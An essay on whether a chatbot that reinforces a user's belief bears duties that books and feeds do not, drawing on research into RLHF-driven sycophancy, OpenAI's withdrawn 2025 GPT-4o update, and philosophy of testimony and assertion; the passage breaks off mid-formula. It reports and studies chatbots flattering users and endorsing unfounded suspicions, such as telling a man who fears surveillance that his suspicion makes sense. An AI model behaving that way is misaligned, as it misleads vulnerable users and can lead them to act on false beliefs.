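# Does a chatbot that reinforces a user's beliefs bear a responsibility that feeds and books do not?

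## The same belief met by a book, a feed and a chatbot

Belief reinforcement means making a person more confident of something they already believe or suspect, whether or not it is true. Books and broadcasts can do this, and so can social media feeds, which show each user a different selection of other people's posts. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can do it by writing a reply to one person. Philosophers, lawyers and chatbot companies disagree about whether that reply creates a responsibility that books and feeds do not have, and about who would bear it.

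Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him. His only evidence is that he has seen a curtain move and a van parked outside. He buys a book on covert surveillance and learns how small a camera can be. A video site then recommends him several clips on the same subject. Finally, he describes the curtain and the van to a chatbot, which replies, "Your suspicion makes sense." After each of these, he is a little surer.

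The book's author wrote about surveillance in general, perhaps ten years before the man opened it, and knew nothing about him. She could have added a chapter on how often people mistake ordinary noises for spying, but every reader would have got it, including one whose neighbours really had drilled through the wall.

The company that runs the video site made none of the clips. Its recommender system, software that selects and ranks content for each user, had a record of what the man had watched and searched for, but he may not have stated his suspicion in any of it. The company could have shown him fewer such clips or mixed in sceptical ones. It could also have removed a clip, but it had no control over the words in it.

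The man typed his suspicion into the chatbot in his own words and gave his reasons for it. Probably no employee of the company read the message. But the model could have produced a different reply, such as a question about what else he had noticed or a remark that vans park in most streets. The company could have trained and tested the model to produce such replies more often.

Books and feeds are media, which carry content to people without answering them. An interlocutor replies to what a particular person has said. A chatbot does this too, at least outwardly.

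### How a feed selects

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a procedure that the large platforms share. Software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. It then estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch, like or comment on each one, based mainly on how similar users treated similar posts, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top.

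Since users can react in many ways, platforms add the predictions up. X (2026), in its published description of its feed, gives the formula as

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

and lists fifteen actions. Likes and reposts count in a post's favour, while blocking, muting and reporting count against it. LinkedIn's engineers describe the same design in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), with long pauses over a post among the actions that count.

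According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks videos mainly by expected watch time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man has a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a clip about hidden cameras and would watch six minutes of it, so its expected watch time is 2.4 minutes. A clip on why people wrongly feel watched might have a 10 per cent chance of a click and hold him for five minutes, for an expected half a minute. The first clip ranks higher, and the calculation ignores whether anyone is watching him. The philosophy paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares this reasoning to an actuary's. The match is imperfect, but the system does treat the man as a member of a class of similar viewers, much as an insurer treats a driver.

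Both companies and viewers have some control over the result. YouTube reported that changes it announced in 2019 led to a 70 per cent drop that year in the time US viewers spent on recommended "borderline" content from channels they did not subscribe to. According to YouTube's help page, viewers can mark a video as uninteresting or delete their watch history, and the system uses satisfaction surveys as well as viewing habits.

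Feeds and chatbots can both run on language models, so the technology doesn't distinguish them. X's ranking model is derived from Grok, a chatbot's language model. *PLUM* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a language model that takes a viewer's watch history as its prompt and outputs a code for a video that somebody has already made. YouTube's page for video makers compares recommending videos to suggesting a book or film to a friend. But a friend who lends the man a book on surveillance has not told him that his suspicion makes sense.

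### How a chatbot composes

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the input so far. That input includes the man's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and standing instructions from the company. Some chatbots also store notes from past conversations, known as memory, so a quarrel with the neighbours that he mentioned a month ago can affect today's reply. He can also convey his belief without stating it, for example by asking "Why do they park there every night?"

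Training determines what the model does with this input. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages. Developers start with a model trained to predict large amounts of text, fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it.

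Users often like agreement, which can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that memory sometimes made the problem worse. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked the model.

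Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when ratings have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a program trained on human comparisons, to give each possible reply a score *r*. In the idealised case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

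Suppose a model at first agrees with the man half the time and corrects him half the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 73 per cent with β = 1 and to 88 per cent with β = 2. If the model had at first agreed only 1 per cent of the time, agreement would rise to about 3 per cent with β = 1. If correcting replies earned the extra point instead, β = 1 would reduce agreement from 50 to 27 per cent. The ratings amplify whichever of the model's existing tendencies scores higher.

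Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user had either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, which is a minority, but a large one for questions with a known right answer. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as the man would if he gave "Your suspicion makes sense" a thumbs-up.

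Later research suggests that ratings only partly explain sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small models whose developers had published the version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions fine-tuned on example answers scored at least 92 per cent as high as the same models did after later training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Larger models may differ. Many of the example answers also came from commercial models that had been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have influenced the fine-tuned versions too.

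In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy covers two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models trained only to predict text leaned towards B. A professor's claim moved these models more than the same claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. They rarely dropped an answer because the user objected to it, but every later version the researchers could test showed this behaviour. If the results for exam questions carry over to private suspicions, the man's opening message triggers a habit learned from text prediction. If the chatbot had first suggested a delivery driver and he had replied that he didn't think so, his objection would have triggered the habit from later training.

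Responsibility depends less on the exact stage of training than on who controls it. Users' clicks may enter the training data, but developers choose the text, the example answers and how much a click counts.

### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"The chatbot is responsible" could mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adapts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinctions to AI, and four senses of the word matter in the man's case.

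Causing is the broadest sense of responsibility. In this sense, the book, the clips, the reply and even the curtain are each responsible for his confidence if they helped to raise it.

Being blameworthy requires more. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed: someone must be a moral agent, have caused the outcome, have known enough, have acted freely and have done wrong. The book's author plausibly does not meet the knowledge condition, since she had never heard of the man.

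Answerability means that the person addressed is entitled to demand that the speaker justify or withdraw what they said. If a friend had told the man that his suspicion made sense, he could have asked why, and the friend would have owed him a reason or a retraction. The philosopher Gary Watson, quoted in *Holding others responsible*, describes responsibility as a three-place relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something. Philosophers disagree about whether answerability is distinct from being open to blame. David Shoemaker separates them in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), while Angela Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, defends a single notion of responsibility. If Shoemaker is right, a company that took every reasonable precaution might still owe the man an explanation.

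To owe compensation is to have to make good a loss, usually with money. Someone who did nothing wrong can owe it, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* makes causing a condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the harm. Compensation can also be owed to someone the chatbot never addressed, such as a neighbour whose window the man smashes.

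In each sense of responsibility, the bearer could be the model, the company or the user. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that the model cannot bear duties, because AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents and can have only tasks. In a survey about bail decisions, reported in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree but assigned obligations mainly to the humans. This is evidence about whom people blame, but it doesn't settle whether a model can deserve blame.

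The company made the choices about training, memory and release. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025, when it wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. The user decided to ask and chose the words. In the example he is also the person misled, so blaming him conflicts with protecting him.

### The question with the harm held fixed

Reinforcing a belief is not wrong in itself. The neighbours may really have a camera on his window, and then the man deserves support. But the support should depend on the facts. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is being watched, and he asks a friend who says "that makes sense" to 80 per cent of true suspicions like his and 20 per cent of false ones. If the friend says it, his estimate should rise to 50 per cent. A chatbot that says it 95 per cent of the time in either case gives him no reason to change his estimate.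 If he gives its reply the same weight as the friend's, he becomes more confident without any new evidence, even if he happens to be right.

A chatbot might also be more persuasive than a book. According to the United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right in a personal conflict. But a gripping book would be worrying for the same reason. To isolate the difference that answering makes, suppose that the book, a clip and the chatbot all give the man the same assurance, and that each time he becomes equally confident and smashes the same window. Does being answered individually then add a duty or a wrong? A duty would be something owed to him before or during the reply, such as asking what he had actually seen. He would be wronged if something were done to him beyond the harm, as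 a friend who assures him carelessly may wrong him even if he never acts on it.

It is debatable whether the content is really "held fixed". The sentence "your suspicion makes sense" is about any reader who has a suspicion when it appears in a book, but in the chat it is about this man, his curtain and his van. Someone who thinks it matters that the chatbot addresses him individually can reply that the same words make a different claim in the chat.

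There are four main positions. The first is that the chatbot's reply tells the man something, and the company that offers the chatbot takes on a speaker's duties towards him. The second is that a chatbot asserts nothing, because no one vouches for its sentences in the way that assertion requires, so its reply cannot wrong him as a speaker's words can. The third is that responsibility depends on what a company could foresee and control, whatever the channel, so a company running a feed and one running a chatbot have equal duties if they know as much about the man and are equally able to prevent the harm. The fourth is that responsibility lies mainly with the user, who sought the answer, framed the question and decided to believe the reply.

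## The view that the company takes on a speaker's duties

If a friend tells the man that his neighbours are watching him, he can ask her how she knows, but he has nobody to ask if he sees the van and draws the same conclusion himself. People who think that a chatbot company has a speaker's duties start from this difference. They then have to show that the chatbot's reply is more like the friend's remark than like the van, and that a company should be responsible for a sentence that none of its employees wrote.

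### Telling someone and leaving evidence

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean people telling each other things, considered as a source of knowledge. David Hume explained it as a kind of evidence. We find that people's reports usually match the facts, so we come to treat a report as a sign of the fact, as we treat smoke as a sign of fire. On Hume's account, the man should weigh his friend's remark and the van in the same way, by asking how often such things occur when neighbours really are spying.

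Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that telling people something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Developing an idea of the philosopher Angus Ross, he separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker who freely tells you something assures you that it is true and openly takes responsibility for its truth. For Moran, this is what makes her words a reason to believe.

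Two examples from Paul Grice, whose work on meaning Moran draws on, show the contrast. Anna Klieber (2024) recounts both in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. In one, somebody frames a man for a crime by leaving his handkerchief at the scene. In the other, a parent leaves out a vase that a child has broken so that the other parent will see it. Both want to make someone believe something and may well succeed, but neither has told anyone anything. A detective who finds the handkerchief and arrests the wrong man has been tricked, but he can't complain that somebody broke their word to him.

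Edward Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, breaks the act of telling into steps. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon. She states it as true, and she intends him to gain a right to believe it simply by recognising that she intends this. Once he recognises her intention, she has told him, and he can take up the right by trusting her. Other information can still defeat that right. If she says that it is sunny and he knows that the "window" she is looking at is a very realistic painting, he can trust her and still not believe that it is sunny.

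According to Hinchman, the man slights the woman if he ignores her word, unless he doubts only her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. If he had merely overheard her telling someone else the time, he could have ignored it without slighting anyone. If a third person challenges him about the time, she owes him a reason, which she would not owe an eavesdropper. If she has none to give, she has misled him.

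Speakers know about this burden and sometimes avoid it. In Hinchman's main example, Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother on a visit, but he doesn't want an argument. On the way home he muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks, but she can't demand that he justify it as she could if he had told her directly. Speakers can also avoid the burden openly. Someone who states a fact and adds "don't take my word for it, look it up" still asserts the fact, but no longer invites the listener to trust them about it.

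The difference remains when the harm is the same. Suppose the friend lies to the man on a bus, and a passenger overhears the lie and believes it too. Both may now act on the same false belief. But the friend lied only to the man, so he has a complaint against her that the passenger lacks.

An obvious weakness of the assurance theory, as philosophers call Moran's and Hinchman's approach, is that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it true, and a liar can do so as solemnly as anyone. Hinchman therefore adds that trust gives the listener no right to believe if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is evidence of this that the listener ought to have. A follower of Hume may suspect that the speaker's reliability is then all that justifies the belief. But that dispute is about knowledge, and the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on who is right. It needs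 only the claim, which a follower of Hume can accept, that a person who was told something can hold the teller to it and an onlooker can't.

Hinchman's conditions also apply to sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with a suspicion whether or not it is true is untrustworthy on that subject, so trusting it gives the man no right to believe what it says. Hinchman briefly mentions that people can flatter others into trusting them and sets such cases aside as unusual, but they may be common with a model that training has pushed towards flattery.

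Nothing so far distinguishes chatbots from books. Hinchman allows that a writer can tell things to a journal's readers, so the surveillance book's author can presumably tell things to hers. If she got the size of the cameras wrong, the man could write to her and ask for a correction. But she and the people who made the clips gave their word only about cameras, not about his neighbours. The video site only chose the clips, so it gave no assurance about either. Only the chatbot's reply is, on its face, an assurance about his own suspicion.

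### What a conversation partner owes

A speaker's duties also cover what the other person says. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the term common ground for the information people in a conversation can take for granted. David Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a running score that records who has said what. According to Guido Löhr's summary of their work in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a claim that nobody challenges joins the common ground, and later remarks can build on it.

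Suppose the man writes, "They've put a camera in the van. How far can it see?" and the chatbot gives a distance in metres. In his next message he asks how to block the lens. A few messages later they are discussing which windows to cover, and whether there is a camera has never come up. A chatbot's score is literally a text, because the model's input includes the earlier turns. The camera in the van is now part of the text on which it bases its next reply.

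Sanford Goldberg, in *Conversational Pressure* (2020), argues that people are normally entitled to assume that a silent listener has not rejected what they said. Klieber illustrates this view with two fans of the band Queen. Charly says that "Killer Queen" was the band's best-selling single. Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but doesn't say so, and Charly concludes that Burcu has no objection. Goldberg thinks Charly is entitled to this conclusion because conversation is cooperative, and a cooperative partner who disagrees will say so. A partner who disagrees but keeps quiet risks leaving the speaker with false beliefs about both the subject and the partner's opinion.

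According to Goldberg, the entitlement lapses when objecting would be difficult, rude or dangerous, when the matter is trivial, or when the exchange isn't a cooperative conversation, such as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. Reading a book isn't a conversation either. If the man writes "like the van outside!" in the margin, he can't take the author's silence as agreement.

A chatbot replies to every message, so it is never strictly silent. Klieber distinguishes saying nothing from saying something while leaving another matter out, and she takes Goldberg to be writing about the first. His principle therefore doesn't cover the reply about the camera's range, though his reason for it seems to. It would be odd to tell the man the distance if you thought the van had no camera, so he can reasonably take the answer as accepting his claim. The answer may well mislead him more than silence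 would have.

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects Goldberg's principle. People keep quiet because they are tired, shy or afraid of losing their jobs, or because they are saving their objections for something more important, and others often can't tell which. Objecting may be too risky for women, prisoners and junior staff. Goldberg replies, in a chapter called *Silence Misinterpreted*, that a default assumption can allow for these cases and even helps to explain why silencing people wrongs them. Klieber thinks we have to work out the meaning of a silence case by case.

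Most of Lackey's reasons for silence don't apply to a chatbot, which has no job to lose and doesn't get tired. But a chatbot may also fail to object because it is sycophantic, and the man can't see that from the reply. He is then likely to make the mistake that Lackey warns about and take the lack of an objection as agreement. The company is in a better position than he is to know about the sycophancy.

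Lackey does believe that people have a duty to object. In *The Duty to Object* (2018), she defines an objection as an assertion that someone adds to a conversation to correct the record. The duty covers unwarranted claims as well as false ones, and a speaker can fulfil it without changing anyone's mind. So the friend wouldn't have to prove that nobody is watching the man. She could point out that curtains move and vans park on every street.

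Nobody could object to every falsehood they come across, so this duty usually resembles the duty to give to charity, which lets people choose when, to whom and how much to give. But sometimes people have no such choice, because a particular person is in trouble and there is a particular thing to say. Lackey imagines a scientist at a conference who hears a colleague speak hopefully about a cancer treatment that the scientist has spent three years finding useless and often harmful. The scientist has to speak up immediately. Lackey calls this an epistemic rescue, after Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond.

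This is why a reply, unlike a book, can fail to object. The surveillance book's author may have a general duty to warn readers about false alarms, and she can choose how and when to fulfil it. But the man has made no claim to her that she could correct, and he doesn't make one to the video site by watching its clips. He has made one to the chatbot, which will either question it or let it pass in its next reply.

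Lackey thinks the duty to object becomes more pressing when nobody else objects, and in a private chat nobody else can. She also thinks it grows with the objector's standing, because people listen more to some objectors than to others. She cites an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. The abusers used significantly fewer slurs after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. The account's apparent standing made the rebuke effective, even though software had delivered it.

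One of her reasons for leniency is weaker for chatbots. People have limited time to correct others, while a model can respond to every message it receives. Her other reason still holds. A colleague who raises 35 objections gets a reputation as a complainer, whereas 35 colleagues who raise one each do not. Users would probably learn to ignore a chatbot's objections if it questioned everything, so a duty to object would have to be selective. It would apply when a user is becoming convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, but hardly ever when he is wrong about a Queen single.

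### How the duties could reach a company

Moran, Hinchman, Goldberg and Lackey write about people, who can mean what they say and be ashamed of it. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can assert anything. Paolo Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that it is a true communicative agent, while Yue Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends the idea that AI can give testimony. But the company might have a speaker's duties even if the model can't.

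In proxy speech, one person or thing produces speech that counts as the act of another. A lawyer who accepts an offer for a client, for example, binds the client. In a 2013 article that Löhr quotes, Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion or a promise, and places the ultimate responsibility with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that language systems produce proxy speech acts on behalf of their designers, so the people, groups and corporations behind a system bear the responsibility for its output. Courts sometimes attribute a chatbot's output to the company in a similar way.

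If this is right, the company told the man that his suspicion makes sense. He can ask it for a reason or a retraction, as he could ask his friend, and the company also has the friend's duty to question his grounds. The published version of Lackey's article, *The Duty to Object* (2020), offers some support for giving that duty to an organisation, since she concludes there that it belongs to communities and other collectives rather than to individuals. But she has in mind groups that can share the work of objecting, and a company whose software answers alone has nobody to share it with.

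A client gives a lawyer instructions and usually knows what the case is about, but the chatbot company knows nothing about the van. Löhr attacks the proxy account on this point.

### Löhr's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation where people would normally hold someone responsible, but nobody is a suitable candidate. Philosophers introduced the idea for machines that learn, such as self-driving cars, because their makers can neither predict nor fully control them. Löhr argues that chatbots create a different kind, the speech act responsibility gap. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as asserting or promising, and it normally creates obligations to particular people. If you promise me that you'll mow my lawn, you owe that to me and not to my neighbors. Löhr thinks that users can't make sense of a conversation with an advanced chatbot without treating its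 sentences as assertions and promises. Yet the chatbot seems unable to owe anyone anything, and the company didn't make these assertions to this user.

His examples involve Alexa 2.0, an imaginary successor to Amazon's voice assistant that controls household devices, acts as a companion and goes on learning from its owner. The manual warns buyers not to expect it to get everything right at first. Löhr grants that the proxy account works for purchases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you the apology, just as it would if you had clicked a button on its website. He thinks the account breaks down in three other cases:

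- Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining.
- The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food.
- It promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and doesn't.

In each case Amazon can reply that the device isn't faulty but is still learning. Amazon's engineers didn't choose the device's words and may not be able to find out what went wrong.

Löhr thinks we must either widen our idea of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear it, or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us with no words for what they do. He prefers to widen the idea.

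His best example is the one about the sun, since it would be strange to resent Amazon over one wrong remark about the weather. But resentment goes with blame, which Shoemaker separates from answerability. If a shop assistant gives you the wrong opening hours over the phone, you don't resent the owner, who may be on holiday. You can still expect the shop to correct the mistake, even if it explains that "our assistant is still learning".

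A company can withdraw a statement or make good a promise without knowing what happened inside the model, so Löhr's example of the missed purchase is weaker than it looks. Löhr points out that Amazon can't discover why Alexa missed the purchase, but a shop that loses an order owes the customer an apology even if it never finds out why. The oven example adds little, because an ordinary timer that failed would leave the food just as cold, though it makes no statements.

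Löhr's own concessions further weaken his argument. He accepts that Amazon is responsible if Alexa makes racist remarks, because the company can fix the problem. But Amazon's engineers chose neither the words of those remarks nor the words about the sun. If being able to correct the system makes Amazon responsible for the racist remarks, lack of control over a particular sentence can't excuse it for the words about the sun. He also accepts that Amazon is liable when mistakes continue for months. Sycophancy is that kind of mistake, since it recurs across many replies and a company can measure and reduce it. OpenAI did so in 2025, when it withdrew its flattering update.

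Amazon can blame the year Alexa 2.0 spent in its owner's kitchen, but that excuse is much weaker for the company behind the man's chatbot. ChatGPT's memory only adds to the model's input and leaves the network as the company trained it, although Löhr writes that today's chat apps adjust their networks to each user.

Neither side of the dilemma is quite as Löhr presents it. Widening responsibility to include the chatbot would do little for the man. The chatbot could apologise to him at once, but the next user with a similar suspicion would get the same answer unless the company changed the model. On the other side, people say a clock says noon without supposing it owes them the right time. Löhr allows in a footnote that it may be possible to understand speech acts without obligations. If so, we could deny that chatbots speak and still have words for what they do.

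### Answering for a policy of replying

Löhr is right that nobody at the company intended this man to believe anything about his neighbours, a point the proxy account tends to blur. So by Hinchman's definition, the company didn't tell him that his suspicion makes sense, because telling requires an intention about the particular claim.

The best reply is that a company can be answerable for a policy. The owner of a telephone helpline might instruct the staff to answer every caller at once and reassure them all. A caller describes the curtain and the van, and the person on the line says that his suspicion makes sense. The owner never heard the call and has no opinion about the van, but the caller can still ask him why the helpline endorses suspicions on so little evidence, and ask him to withdraw the endorsement. Someone who had only read about the helpline could also criticise the policy,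 but the caller has a complaint of his own because the staff applied the policy to him, in answer to what he had said.

The chatbot company has adopted a similar policy. It offers a reply to anything anyone types, and it trains the model to give some replies rather than others. It vouches for a way of answering but not for each answer, which is less than a friend does. Although the man can't expect the company to know whether there is a camera in the van, he can expect it to have a defensible way of replying to people who think there is one.

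Hinchman gives the example of a party to which you mean to invite only the people on your block. You put the invitations up carelessly, and strangers from other streets turn up. You could say that they weren't invited, but you would have to take responsibility for leading them to think they were. A company is in a similar position if it never meant to vouch for the man's suspicion but built a chatbot that answers in the words a friend would use. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough to relieve the company of that responsibility. Hinchman's careful speaker declines to vouch for a particular claim as she makes it, and says where to look it up. A standing notice applies equally to every reply, and the man may not read it. If he does, it appears beside a statement that his suspicion makes sense.

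The video site also has a policy, and the man can ask why it keeps showing him clips about hidden cameras. But the site would be defending its selection of clips, and it could do so by saying that he kept watching, without taking any view on his neighbours. The chatbot company has to defend a reply that did take a view on them, and it can't do that by saying that he liked the reply.

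## The view that a chatbot says nothing

The company might object that nobody formed an opinion about the man's neighbours. A model calculated which words were likely to follow his message and to earn a good rating, and it produced "Your suspicion makes sense." The sentence can still harm him, as a faulty smoke alarm can, but if nobody meant it, no speaker has wronged him.

Some philosophers go further and deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think meaning requires much less. On their view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning, and is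 true, even if the chatbot that produced it has no mind and meant nothing by it. They add that we couldn't call a reply sycophantic unless it meant something.

Stone and Stojnić seem to be right about this, but the company doesn't need the stronger claim. Although the man understood the sentence, the company only has to show that nobody said it to him.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give an argument for this conclusion:

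1. Asserting something is an action, and only an agent who can be morally responsible can perform it.
2. Machines can't be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines assert nothing, and their output isn't testimony.

They take the first premise from the philosopher Robert Brandom. If you assert that a thing is made of copper, you commit yourself to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and you owe others a defence if they challenge you. Some of the commitments are practical. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't think to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words mean. Brandom also imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as you could from a light sensor,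 but the parrot hasn't told you so.

The second premise is close to a consensus in AI ethics. Sparrow and Flenady hold it for an unusual reason. They think remorse and punishment make sense only for a being whose face and body could show us whether the remorse was real. But their argument works with any other reason for thinking machines can't be responsible.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a human vouches for it. We rarely notice this because somebody has usually vouched for the machine before we use it. A person who vouches for it can't hand the responsibility back afterwards, since "the machine said so" may excuse a mistake but doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about the opposite error, blaming people for claims they never made and couldn't check.

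Critics object to different parts of the argument. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller deny that only a responsible agent can make an assertion. They ask why a loudspeaker announcement at an airport would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would reject the same premise, because they think theories of assertion are too closely modelled on human beings. Löhr would give up the premise that machines can't be responsible. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the character a user talks to is real and has a mind, but having a mind isn't enough for responsibility, since cats have minds and we don't ask them to justify themselves. Defenders of proxy speech can accept both premises and say that the company is making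 the assertion.

The airport example supports the proxy account more than it supports Freiman and Miller. If the computer announces the wrong gate, passengers will complain to the airport that chose to use it, not to the computer.

### What a machine would need in order to assert

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current chatbots assert anything, but they don't rely on moral agency. They hold that a machine can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and if the people who deal with it can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion.

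A model trained only to predict text fails the function test, because the function of its outputs is to be probable. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may pass that test, but it fails the sanction test. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a current chatbot is conscious or cares about anything, so a loss of credibility isn't bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The presses make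 the thermometer correct itself but don't punish it, so its readings still aren't assertions.

Customers may leave a chatbot company if they stop believing its chatbot's answers, so users can sanction the company even if they can't sanction the model.

Under the function test, if training has given a reply the function of pleasing the user, the reply is further from being an assertion than an honest one would be. If a company could escape a speaker's duties on that ground, it would owe its users less the more its chatbot flattered them. That is a good reason not to make the company's responsibility depend on whether the model asserts.

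Williams and Bayne think the debate wrongly treats assertion as all or nothing. Chatbots give information, switch between stating, asking and pretending, and often defend or withdraw what they have stated. But they may not fully understand their words, and it is doubtful that they have proper beliefs and intentions or can track what a listener thinks. Small children are in a similar position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. The self-calibrating thermometer doesn't, because it can't explain or defend its readings.

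This is a plausible description of what chatbots can do, but responsibility doesn't obviously come in matching degrees. If a toddler told the man that his neighbours were watching him, he couldn't demand even a partial justification from her, but he could reasonably complain to whoever had given her the job of answering him.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from what we owe a conversation partner. Cooperative speakers consider what the other person wants from the conversation and try to get things right for them, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint project, people who receive this respect ought to return it, since otherwise they are free riding. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for the man, he would owe it the same. But he owes it none, since he can close the tab in the middle of a reply without wronging anyone, whereas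 he would owe a friend an apology for walking away in mid-sentence. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for him, isn't a cooperative speaker, and therefore can't assert, because assertion in the full sense passes on knowledge through cooperation.

Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

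The closed tab may show only that a chatbot can't be hurt. To conclude that the chatbot has no respect for the man, Almotahari also needs the principle that real respect always creates a debt. But Almotahari allows that an adult can show discursive respect to a very young child who owes none in return, and explains this by the difference in their abilities. A critic could say that chatbots are another exception, since they have no needs for a user to consider.

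But Goldberg's principle about silence covers only cooperative conversations. If Almotahari is right, the man can't appeal to it, even though the exchange looked cooperative to him in every way.

### Reading the reply as an instrument

If the reply isn't testimony, the man might still learn from it as he learns from a thermometer. According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, you are justified in believing a thermometer if it is reliable and you have grounds for assuming so, such as having seen it get the temperature right before. Chatbots don't fit this model neatly, because they produce sentences and thermometers don't. They also don't fit standard theories of testimony, which require a testifier with intentions or responsibility. Freiman has therefore proposed a third category, technology-based beliefs. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman hasn't yet said when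 such beliefs are justified.

Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. Users who take a reply at face value treat the chatbot as a testifier, while those who correct for its quirks and draw their own conclusion treat it as an instrument. People correct in the same way for a clock they have set ten minutes fast, and sometimes for each other. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks, took this as a sign that prices would soon fall, and sold his shares.

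For users who take replies at face value, a lot depends on how well they can sort true ones from false ones. Iizuka gives a simple model. If a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and the user judges each one correctly with probability *b*, the share of accepted statements that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

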